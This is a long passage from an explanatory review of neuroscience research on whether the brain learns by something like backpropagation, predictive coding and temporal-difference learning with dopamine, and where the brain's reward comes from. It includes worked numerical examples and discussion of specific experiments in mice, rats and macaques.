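This result suggests that the signals are necessary for learning, but the light that removed them also reduced the rate of events at the cell bodies nearly fivefold. The researchers reset the target to suit the reduced activity, so the task should not have been harder at the start. But many forms of plasticity depend on neurons being active, so the quieted cells may have been less able to change. A more specific test would reverse the dendritic signals without changing the neurons' overall activity.

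### What the opposite signals could mean

The dendritic signals that Francioni and colleagues recorded followed the change in the error, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Suppose the stripes are at 30 degrees and the target is 90. The error is the same whether the stripes have just come from 15 degrees or from 45, so backpropagation would increase activity in P+ and decrease it in P− in both cases. The recorded signals had opposite signs in the two cases.

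The dendritic signal could also be part of how the mouse controls the stripes. Input to a P+ neuron's dendrite might help drive that neuron, which would turn the stripes towards the target, and the falling error would then be an effect of the signal. The comparison between equally active cell bodies counts against a simple version of this explanation, and the signs of the signals also predicted how the neurons' activity changed over the following days. But Francioni and colleagues did not measure the synapses, and they leave open how much the signals serve to change synapses and how much they are part of what the neurons are computing at the time.

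Even if the signals do teach, teaching each neuron separately is not by itself gradient descent. A gradient also specifies how much each connection should change, and the experiment tested mainly the direction of change. The computer linked the chosen neurons directly to the stripes, so the experiment did not show whether errors can travel back through several layers of cortex. Some neurons outside both groups received similar signals if their activity tended to correlate with that of P+ or P−. Backpropagation would have given these neurons no error unless they influenced the neurons that controlled the stripes, which they may have done.

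The source of the signals is also unknown. They might come from higher cortical areas, from local circuits, or partly from dopamine, which usually carries the same signal to many neurons.

The experimenters chose the objective, which is the most important limit on what the results can show about what brains want. The angle of the stripes presumably mattered to the mice only because it led to sugar water. If the teaching interpretation is right, cortical neurons can receive individual instructions that serve a goal the experimenters had only just introduced. This fits Byrnes's point that a learning algorithm alone determines almost nothing about goals.

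### Other ways to assign credit

Several theories could explain opposite signals in neurons with opposite roles. In one, by Galloni and colleagues, each dendrite compares excitation from the layer above with inhibition from neighbouring cells. While the network processes an image, the inhibition learns to cancel the excitation, so the dendrite stays inactive. A teaching signal then pushes the output neurons towards the right answer. This changes the excitation coming down, so the inhibition no longer cancels it. The remaining imbalance in each dendrite indicates whether that neuron should be more or less active.

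The model can learn to recognize handwritten digits. When the researchers removed the downward signals and trained the same kind of network with Hebbian plasticity alone, its neurons became selective, but often to the wrong features, and it recognized digits poorly. This supports the view that useful learning across several layers needs some information about the task from higher layers. The model still needs someone to supply the right answer, and in the simulations the nudge comes only after the network has settled.

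In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) doubt that dendrites compute the errors. They simulated two earlier models in which dendrites do this and found that neither could learn well with more than two cortical areas. Those models also need inhibitory cells to copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly, which is unlikely because inhibitory cells combine input from many neurons.

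In their own model, each area has one population of neurons that represents things and a separate one that represents errors. The errors pass from area to area through the error neurons, which also send each representing neuron its own correction. Both streams run continuously, so the model doesn't need phases. Its connections between areas follow measurements from the visual cortex of macaques. The model approximates backpropagation and learns with many areas. Its error neurons have linear outputs, which can be negative, so real neurons would have to signal a negative error some other way, perhaps by firing below a baseline rate.

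Independent evidence for error neurons comes from many experiments in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, which have found cells that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected, especially in the upper layers of the cortex. Max and colleagues point out that one version of their model fits the results of the mouse experiment. If error neurons send their output to the apical dendrites, a researcher recording there would detect the errors whichever cells had computed them. The mouse experiment therefore supports individual teaching signals more strongly than it supports any account of their origin. Scheib, Newman and colleagues, in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, also found that dendrites and cell bodies carry different information during learning, including about corrections to movements.

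In backpropagation, the connections change first, and this alters the network's activity the next time it runs. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose a more radical alternative, called prospective configuration, in which the activity changes first. The neurons settle into the pattern they would need to predict the outcome correctly, and the connections then change to make that pattern easier to reach.

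Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Ideally it should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose the sight of the river drives one hidden neuron, which drives both expectations, and all three connections have strength 1. The bear then expects a sound of 1 and a smell of 1, but senses a sound of 0 and a smell of 1.

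Backpropagation, with a loss of half the squared error and a step size of 0.2, weakens the connection from the hidden neuron to the sound to 0.8. It also weakens the connection from the sight to the hidden neuron to 0.8, because that neuron contributed to the mistake. At the next river, the bear's prediction of the sound improves to 0.64, but its prediction of the smell worsens to 0.8.

In prospective configuration, the network holds the outputs at what the bear actually sensed and lets the hidden neuron settle where the total squared mismatch is lowest. The hidden neuron has a mismatch with the sight, which calls for an activity of 1, and with both outputs:

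E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

The minimum is at h = ⅔. At that activity the network predicts too much sound and too little smell, so the connection to the smell grows to about 1.04 while the other two shrink to 0.93 and 0.91. The bear now expects a sound of 0.85 and a smell of 0.97. The expected sound has fallen less than before, but for the same amount of correction to the sound, the expected smell of salmon falls less than a third as much.

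In simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network and did better when a network had to learn from one experience at a time. It also reproduced results from human and rat experiments that backpropagation did not explain. It is an alternative to backpropagation, but it is still consistent with the idea that brains reduce losses, because the network reduces the mismatch E. The results of the mouse experiment are not yet enough to distinguish between the two methods. Francioni and colleagues think that their results may also fit target propagation, a close relative of prospective configuration in which higher layers send lower ones a desired pattern of activity instead of an error.

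A different objection is that the cortex has no overall loss to reduce. Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, argue that no central teacher supplies explicit errors and that synapses follow local rules without a global objective. They describe research that followed individual synapses in mice and found different rules on different branches of the same neuron. Some synapses strengthened when their input coincided with the neuron's firing, and others changed whether or not it fired.

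There could still be a common objective. The model of Galloni and colleagues uses one rule for the excitatory synapses and another for the inhibitory synapses on the dendrites, and the two rules together reduce a single error. Feng and Du also suggest that the brain solves credit assignment by broadcasting reward and punishment while synapses vary locally. That would itself pursue an overall objective, though slowly. They have better reason to doubt that one loss governs the whole brain. Marblestone and colleagues already expected losses to differ between areas, and an experiment on one area and one task can't show that all areas share one.

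### Comparing trained networks with brains

Researchers usually look for a cortical loss by training artificial networks on several candidate losses and seeing which network most resembles the brain. They might train one network to name the objects in photographs and another to learn from photographs without labels. They then show the same photographs to both networks and to a monkey, while recording from neurons in the monkey's visual cortex. For each neuron, a linear regression finds the weighted sum of a network's units that best matches the neuron's responses. The network's score depends on how well this weighted sum predicts responses to new photographs.

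Deep networks match the visual cortex better than older computer vision systems do, and networks that learn to navigate develop units resembling cells in the brain's navigation system. Networks that learn without labels match the visual cortex about as well as those that learn with them. A young animal gets very few labels, so a theory that required them would be hard to believe.

Identifying one loss has proved much harder. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* plotted its scores for vision on nine datasets and found they had stayed roughly flat for six years. Over the same period, networks improved enormously on most other benchmarks. Image classifiers even became less brain-like as they got very good at classifying images.

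Part of the problem is that linear regression can fit a neuron equally well from different sets of units. Suppose a neuron's response is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are two features of an image. Regression can match it perfectly using a network with one unit for *a* and one for *b*, or a network whose units compute *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, since 1.5(*a* + *b*) + 0.5(*a* − *b*) = 2*a* + *b*. The two networks would get the same score even if they had learned their units by reducing quite different losses.

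*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests further reasons why the benchmark is flat. Engineers built most of the networks on it to solve similar tasks, so the networks may all have learned similar features. The scores are also noisy, partly because the regression often has many more weights than observations, and small changes in the scoring method can reorder the networks. The flat benchmark has therefore given researchers little guidance about which loss to try next, but it does not show that the cortex has no loss.

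### Is the cortex learning to predict?

Prediction error is probably the leading candidate for a loss that operates across much of the cortex. Nobody needs to supply the right answers, because the brain can compare each prediction with the input that follows. It would also explain why so many areas contain neurons that respond to mismatches between expected and actual input. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to revise its predictions and improve its model of the world.

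Much of the recent argument concerns language, because language models learn by predicting the next word. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analysed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. The activity of language models predicted the brain's responses, and did so better when the researchers added predictions that reached further ahead. A review, *Linguistics and human brain*, reports that a word's surprise, which is higher when the word is less probable in its context, also reliably predicts neural responses.

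Language models may resemble the brain for reasons other than both having learned to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested the word-prediction explanation with scans of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcasts. They took 97 representations of language from various models, mostly from the layers of neural networks, and measured how well each predicted the brain's responses. Representations that were better for predicting the next word were also better for predicting the brain's responses, with a correlation of 0.85.

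But the same representations also transferred better to other tasks. Antonello and Huth measured how easily each one could be converted into a representation from a network that translates English into German, and this also correlated strongly with how well it matched the brain. This is probably because good representations contain many useful features of language, such as grammar and topic, that can be learned from any of several tasks. The correlation doesn't suggest that the podcast listeners' brains learned English by translating it into German.

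*NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes the result as showing that prediction and translation objectives lead to equally good models of the brain. The study's evidence is less direct, because it compared trends across 97 representations rather than two networks that differed only in their objective. The evidence still undermines the inference that a model that matches the brain well must share its loss.

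Antonello and Huth add that a language model's middle layers predict brain activity better than the layers that are best at predicting the next word, in nearly every part of the cortex they examined. This counts against the claim that the cortex mostly represents upcoming words. It counts less against the claim that the cortex learned by prediction, because the middle layers also got their features from training on next-word prediction. What each part of a network represents need not show which loss trained the network. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain may do predictive coding, even if this kind of evidence can't prove it.

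Two groups found that they could relate brain activity to a word well before the listener heard it, which seemed to be more direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) explains why a reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues undermines this evidence. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so activity that represents only the current words already contains information about the next one. For example, someone who hears "Statue of" will very often hear "Liberty" next.

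Schönmann and colleagues showed this by testing two systems that make no predictions in place of the brain. One represented only the meaning of the current word, and the other only the current sound. Both showed the same signs of predicting upcoming words that researchers had found in the brain. The effect remained even after they subtracted the part of each word that can be predicted from the previous word, a common way to correct for such dependencies. The brain may well predict words, but these recordings would look much the same if it did not.

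Experiments in which the candidates predict different results would separate them better. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommends choosing images or sounds to which rival networks respond differently, ideally during the recording, so that each result can guide the choice of the next stimulus. It also recommends comparing a wider range of losses and checking the results by intervening in real neural circuits. Researchers have begun to combine these methods in flies, helped by a complete map of the fly brain's connections.

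The mouse experiment offers another approach because researchers control what each neuron's activity leads to. They could arrange the task so that more activity in certain neurons brought more sugar water but made the stripes move less predictably. Those neurons would then need to be less active to reduce errors in predicting the stripes, but more active to obtain reward. The sign of the signals in their dendrites, and how their connections changed afterwards, could indicate which objective was guiding them.

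## Is dopamine the error signal of a reward-learning algorithm?

The mice that learned to control the stripes were working for sugar water, so some signal in their brains had to connect the reward with what they had done to get it. The best-known candidate is dopamine, a chemical that small groups of midbrain neurons release in many other brain areas. According to the reward prediction error hypothesis, the activity of these neurons represents the error in an algorithm called temporal difference learning. Researchers have replicated the central finding many times, but since 2022 several laboratories have reported results that the standard version of the hypothesis does not predict.

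### The temporal difference rule

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal difference learning in the 1980s. It lets a learner improve its predictions of reward at every moment, without waiting to see how everything turns out. At each step the learner calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward at this step, V is the predicted value of a state (a situation as the learner represents it), and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things go better than predicted and negative when they go worse. The learner multiplies δ by a learning rate and adds the result to V(current state).

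For example, suppose a tone sounds at rare, unpredictable times and a reward of 1 always follows it. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and γ be 1, so there is no discounting. On the first trial, the tone has a predicted value of 0, so the error at the reward is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the tone's predicted value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the reward is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. There is now also an error of about 0.5 when the tone starts, because the predicted value rises from about 0 during the wait to 0.5.

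| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | about 1 | about 0 |

The error has moved from the reward to the tone. If the reward then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If a lamp starts lighting up before each tone, the learner will use the error at the tone to learn that the lamp predicts the reward. Predictions can spread backwards in this way to events long before the reward, which has made the rule useful in AI, such as in programs that play backgammon.

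### The case for dopamine

In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) compared this pattern with recordings from dopamine neurons in macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55–80% of the recorded neurons behaved almost exactly as the rule predicts. They fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Later experiments found the same pattern in other species and tasks.

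These were correlations, so they could not show that dopamine causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does, using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, and an experimenter adds a lamp to the tone, the rat learns little about the lamp. According to the rule, this is because the tone already predicts the sugar, so there is no error to learn from. The researchers used optogenetics, which genetically modifies neurons so that light can switch them on or off, to activate rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived. These rats did learn about the new cue. Other researchers found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons acts like a disappointing outcome.

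Until recently nobody knew how neurons might do the subtraction. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, traced it to connections between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons. D1 neurons are in the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. The work came from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, and most of the experiments concerned the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum.

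A natural reward triggers learning throughout the brain, so the researchers replaced it with light that released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. They calibrated the light to match a mouse's dopamine response to a drop of water. One odour preceded the light on 75% of trials, and another odour never did. Over days of training, five mice developed a dopamine response to the first odour and a dip in dopamine when the light did not follow. Their D1 neurons also responded more and more to the odour, but not to the dopamine itself, as one would expect of neurons that represent predicted value.

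The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice without this training. Dopamine rose briefly when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended. During steady stimulation it settled below its normal level, which the rule also predicts. If predicted value stays at 1 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step. If the circuit only measured how fast its input was changing, dopamine would have returned to its normal level. Campbell and colleagues used the size of these effects to estimate γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for about half as much as an immediate one.

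This is good evidence that the subtraction is built into the circuit, but it does not show how much of an animal's learning depends on it. The trained responses to the odour were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The circuit would also calculate the temporal difference of whatever the D1 neurons signalled, whether or not they had learned accurate predictions. In an experiment with real water, silencing the nucleus accumbens in trained mice sharply increased the dopamine response to predicted water, but not the response to unpredicted water. So the nucleus accumbens seems to supply a prediction that dopamine neurons subtract in ordinary conditioning. However, Uchida told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that he does not claim all reward learning depends on temporal difference learning, or even on dopamine.

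### Looking back from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco has proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose an animal hears 40 tones in an hour and gets 10 rewards, each just after a tone. A tone therefore preceded 100% of the rewards. The animal can use Bayes' rule to turn this into a forward prediction, multiplying it by the ratio of rewards to tones. The result is 100% × 10/40 = 25%, the proportion of tones that lead to a reward. Since rewards are rarer than cues, looking back from each reward may take less work than predicting what will follow every cue.

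On this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) showed in simulations that the theory can reproduce many of the classic findings, including the unblocking that Steinberg and colleagues produced. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the paper, then designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice.

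In the simplest test, untrained mice received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A reward prediction error should be largest at the start, when the sugar is a complete surprise, and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. Jeong and colleagues doubt that the sugar was becoming more attractive, because the mice licked it up at high rates from the first drop.

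In another test, the researchers taught mice that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. If γ is 0.9 per second, the tone's predicted value should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice soon began licking later, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. In a separate test, the researchers stopped giving the sugar, and the dopamine response persisted well after the mice had stopped licking.

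Defenders of the standard theory reply that the error depends on which states an animal distinguishes, and that the critics' version of the theory uses the wrong states. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), also from Uchida's laboratory, Qian, Burrell and colleagues taught mice that water followed an odour 75% of the time. They then added water on other trials, with no cue for one group and preceded by a new odour for the other. In the uncued group, licking and dopamine responses to the original odour dropped. In the cued group, licking held steady and the dopamine response fell less.

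The original odour preceded half of all the water in both groups, so how often it preceded water does not by itself explain the difference. The temporal difference rule can explain it if the mice also represent the time between trials. When water can arrive without warning, waiting acquires a predicted value. If this value rises from 0 to 0.3, say, while the odour's predicted value stays at 0.75, the error when the odour arrives falls from 0.75 to 0.45. If an odour announces the extra water, the mice have less reason to expect any while they wait. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that these results reaffirm the standard theory.

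However, theorists have a lot of freedom in choosing the states. One version of the rule, which assumes that mice time the whole task perfectly, wrongly predicts about the same drop in both groups. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this concern about freedom by training artificial networks within the temporal difference framework and letting them form their own states, which came to resemble those in the researchers' best model.

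*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the retrospective theory by pointing out that mice may generalize between two odours that precede the same water. If so, the announced water still followed something like the original odour, which could have protected what the mice had learned about the original. One could test this by announcing the extra water with a flash instead of an odour. The mice should then generalize less, so on the retrospective theory their response to the original odour should drop further. There is also supporting evidence from rats. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrospective model fitted dopamine better than standard reinforcement learning did.

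### How much to learn from each reward

In the example with the tone, the error halves on every trial, whether the trials are a minute or an hour apart. Real mice learn differently. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, also from Namboodiri's laboratory, trained groups of mice to associate a tone with sugar and varied only the time between trials:

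| Time between trials | Average trials before mice licked in anticipation |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 1 minute | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 |

Mice needed about a tenth as many trials to learn when the gap between trials was ten times longer, so total training time hardly changed. This held for gaps of up to ten minutes. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with one-minute gaps and after 3.6 with ten-minute gaps. The rule broke down with one-hour gaps, for which it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

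The time between rewards seems to matter more than the time between tones. When the researchers kept the one-minute gaps but gave sugar after only half of the tones, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. The number of trials per day does not explain the effect, because mice with one-minute gaps but only six trials a day learned about as slowly per trial as mice with 50.

The retrospective theory predicts this proportion because the animal updates its backward association only when a reward arrives. If rewards are rare, each update has to count for more to reflect the same period of experience. Burke and colleagues also tried a temporal difference model whose learning rate grows with the time between rewards. It approximately fit the behaviour but did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. They call the adjustment ad hoc, since a temporal difference learner updates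 its predictions at every moment and not just at rewards.

This is a fair objection to temporal difference learning as a full account of how animals learn, but a weaker objection to the claim that dopamine represents an error, because the brain could use another signal to set how much it learns from each error.

The late appearance of dopamine dips is more of a problem for that claim. Under the rule, a missing reward should produce a negative error as soon as the tone has any predicted value. In the mice that got sugar half the time, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but dips when the sugar was missing appeared only after about 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a modified theory might explain the delay, if mice first learn that a reward is coming and only later learn when.

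### Errors about actions

Some dopamine signals in other parts of the striatum appear to have little to do with reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied the tail, the rearmost part of the striatum, in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Mice heard a cluster of tones and had to go to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, but did not respond significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

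The researchers interpret this signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it had predicted that action. If a mouse nearly always goes left after a certain sound, and the prediction is 0.8, going left again gives an error of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Consistent with this interpretation, the signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew when they made a familiar movement after an unfamiliar sound. Stimulating dopamine in the tail during a movement made mice more likely to repeat that choice on later trials, but stimulating it when the outcome arrived did not.

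An animal with only this signal could not learn the task, because it would keep repeating whatever it already did, including choosing at random. In simulations, the signal became useful once a reward-based learner had started to choose correctly, because it then strengthened the correct choices. Similarly, in mice, silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

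Defenders of the reward prediction error hypothesis can accept all of this. In the same task, Greenstreet and colleagues found signals consistent with reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Their results count against the broader idea that all dopamine neurons carry the same signal.

### Errors about events that bring no reward

Prediction errors about neutral events are harder to reconcile with a reward-learning algorithm when they occur in the nucleus accumbens itself. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, played rats pairs of sounds, A followed by B and C followed by D, without giving them any food. At first every sound produced a burst of dopamine. All the bursts shrank with repetition, but those to B and D, the sounds the rats could predict, shrank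 faster.

Novelty could explain the general decline. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new neutral cues trigger dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades as the cues become familiar. But when Costa and colleagues reversed the order of the sounds in a second group of rats, the responses to B and D returned at once, which novelty does not explain, because the rats had heard both sounds many times. In a third group, the researchers swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C, and the responses also increased, but more slowly.

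When B later led to food, the same sites in the first group showed ordinary reward prediction errors. Earlier optogenetic experiments found that activating dopamine neurons can produce learning about pairs of neutral stimuli and that silencing them can prevent it. The signal therefore probably helps the rats learn which sound follows which.

Defenders of the hypothesis could argue that unfamiliar sounds are rewarding in themselves, or that the rats had come to associate sounds in general with food. Costa and colleagues reply that the responses to A and C should then have grown during training, as the response to B did once B predicted food. Another defence is that the brain learns several predicted values in parallel, one for each kind of reward. This can explain why dopamine neurons respond when one food replaces another that the animal likes equally, but it does not easily explain why they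 respond to sounds that predict no reward. Defenders could also count any unpredicted event as rewarding, but "reward prediction error" would then mean little more than "prediction error".

The evidence is limited by small groups, of 14, 5 and 6 rats, and by one unexpected result. After B had led to food, control rats searched for food more during A than during C, which shows that they had connected A with B, but their dopamine responses to A and C were similar.

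### Dopamine ramps

Once an animal has fully learned where a reward is, the rule predicts no further errors on the way there. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 discovery that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens still rises steadily as animals approach a reward they expect. Some researchers took these ramps to mean that dopamine represents predicted value or motivation instead of an error.

The simplest reply is that predicted value may rise more and more steeply toward the goal. If it is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 at successive points on a track, and γ is 1, the errors between them are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which form a ramp. This reply works only if something prevents further learning from removing the errors.

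A more elaborate reply is that the brain has two estimates of future reward. One comes quickly from a mental map, since an animal that has found food at the end of a track can then judge its distance to the food from any point. The other is a stored value that temporal difference learning builds up slowly. On this account, the brain computes the error by using both estimates to value the next state and subtracting only the stored estimate for the current state, because the error has to correct only the stored estimate.

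For example, let γ be 0.5, and suppose the map predicts values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the last three places before the reward, while the stored estimates are still 0. If the next state's value is the average of the two estimates, the errors on entering the three places are about 0.06, 0.13 and 0.25. As the stored estimates approach the map's values, the ramp disappears.

Dopamine ramps do fade in mice that run along the same track for a long time, and they return if experimenters swap the large and small rewards at its ends. In a virtual corridor, a sudden jump towards the reward produces a brief burst of dopamine, and longer jumps produce larger bursts. This pattern fits a prediction error better than predicted value itself. The two-estimate theory also predicts that silencing the pathway from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons would eliminate ramps. If the theory is right, dopamine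 is still a reward prediction error, but the brain calculates it partly from stored predictions and partly from a model of the world.

### One signal or several?

There is strong evidence that some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between what happens and what the animal predicted, and that these responses cause learning. The evidence is strongest for the pathway from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, researchers disagree about whether the signal concerns only reward and whether the temporal difference rule describes it better than a retrospective theory does. Campbell and colleagues' work makes the rule hard to dismiss altogether, but Namboodiri told Mesa that the work does not "totally rule out" the retrospective theory, which also involves comparing one state with the previous one.

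The idea that a single number trains the whole brain has much less support. In the original macaque experiments, 20–45% of dopamine neurons did not show the pattern. Dudhabhate and Costa report that neurons projecting to different regions differ in their genes as well as their activity, and that some track movement or the recent history of rewards. In the cortex, the opposite signals that Francioni and colleagues found could not come from one broadcast number alone. Campbell and colleagues did find a similar subtraction in three parts of the striatum, so the brain may apply one kind of calculation to several inputs. Inferring a reward function from dopamine recordings would therefore require knowing which pathway the recordings came from and which states the animal distinguished.

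### Learning from reward without maximizing it

Even a perfect temporal difference learner might not get as much reward as it could. The rule estimates how much reward to expect given the way the animal currently behaves. Suppose a mouse always visits a port on the left that gives one drop of water, and has never tried a port on the right that gives three. Once the mouse expects one drop, the error is zero, and the signal doesn't indicate that the mouse could do better. The mouse will find out only if something else, such as curiosity or chance, leads it to try the port on the right.

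Discounting can also reduce the total. At a γ of 0.53 per second, three drops after two seconds count for 3 × 0.53² = 0.84, which is less than one drop now. Campbell and colleagues suggest that different dopamine neurons may have different discount factors, and that the brain may combine them. An animal's preferences could then reverse with time. Suppose half of the neurons have a discount factor of 0.5 per second and half have 0.9, and the brain averages them. A reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 1.3 in one second, by 1 to 0.91. But if both rewards are delayed by another ten seconds, the larger one is worth more, by about 0.20 to 0.17. An animal like this learns from reward without consistently maximizing any one discounted total.

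Action prediction errors are another reason, because they reinforce an animal's actions regardless of outcome. This usually works well, since the animal probably began repeating the action because it was rewarded. But if the reward moves, the habit may remain. In the part of the primate brain that corresponds to the tail of the striatum, learned associations between cues and actions can last more than 100 days without reward.

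An animal may also learn something without its behaviour changing. Two of the ten mice that Burke and colleagues rewarded half the time never learned to lick in anticipation, but they developed dopamine responses to the tone like those of the others.

All of this takes the reward, the r in the rule, as given. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw pointed out to Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines how much a reward is worth.

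## Where does the brain's reward come from, and is it one function?

When a monkey in an experiment gets a drop of juice, its brain has to turn signals from the tongue, the gut and the blood into something that dopamine neurons can compare with a prediction. That quantity is the reward, the r in the temporal difference rule. A game-playing program needs no such step, because an engineer has already written a rule such as +1 for a win. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment supplies the reward function, as Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correctness is its own reward*, but the monkey's environment supplies only the juice.

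The brain's reward differs in four ways from a textbook reward function, which is usually fixed and returns one number. The brain computes its own reward, sometimes from information that no observer can see, such as a memory. The reward has many components, and how much each one counts depends on the body's needs. It also changes over a lifetime. For example, puberty changes the strength of some drives.

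### Reward as relief from need

Thirst is one of the simplest cases. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it brings the body closer to its ideal state. They measure the distance from that state like this:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current level of something the body regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature, and h* is its set point, or ideal level. The constants n and m determine how steeply D rises as the body moves away from its set points. Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive, but "need" is clearer here, since an innate drive such as thirst contributes only one part of it. The reward is the fall in need:

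r = D before the outcome − D after it

For example, let n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose that only water matters. Need is then the square of the distance from the set point. One unit of water has these effects:

| Shortage of water before drinking | Need before | Need after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The drink is worth nine times as much to the very thirsty animal as to the slightly thirsty one, and an animal that has had enough would rather not have it. This pattern requires n to be larger than m. If n and m were equal, each unit of the drink would be worth the same until the thirst was gone.

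Needs also interact. If the very thirsty animal is also 5 units short of food, its need is √(5⁴ + 5⁴) = 35.4 before the drink and √(4⁴ + 5⁴) = 29.7 after it. The reward for the water falls from 9 to 5.7, even though the animal is just as thirsty.

Under this reward function, an animal that discounts future reward does worse if it lets itself get thirsty in order to enjoy drinking. In the example, going from no shortage to a shortage of 5 gives a reward of −25, and drinking enough to recover gives +25. Without discounting, these cancel out, and the animal has no reason to avoid getting thirsty first. But if the later reward counts for only 0.9 times as much, the total is −25 + 22.5 = −2.5. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for any animal that discounts the future, the behaviour that brings the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted total of need over time. So discounting, which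 can make an animal pass up a larger reward, may also help to keep it healthy.

The theory can explain why animals act before a need arises. Ethanol lowers body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a cue and then an ethanol injection every day for eight days, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up in advance kept its temperature closer to the set point. The simulation fits a known result, but the theory also makes a riskier prediction, that animals can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. On a rival theory, they would respond to the cue only with reflexes such as shivering.

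Water takes time to reach the blood, so the brain has to reward drinking before it can measure the water's effect. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the effect from the taste and feel of what is in the mouth. If they are right, even the reward for water depends partly on an estimate, and an animal will overeat if very tasty food makes the estimate too high. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt, for which dopamine responses depend on both the taste and the animal's need for sodium.

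The theory is less helpful for rewards that have no obvious set point. One could invent a set point for curiosity or music, but a theorist free to choose the needs as well as n and m could probably fit almost any behaviour.

### A standard the animal has to learn

A young male zebra finch typically memorizes the song of an adult male, his tutor, by 35 days of age, and then practises until his own song settles at around 90 days. No bodily need specifies which song he learns, and nobody rewards him for a good copy. A note that is right for him may be wrong for a finch with a different tutor, so his brain has to build part of its reward function from experience.

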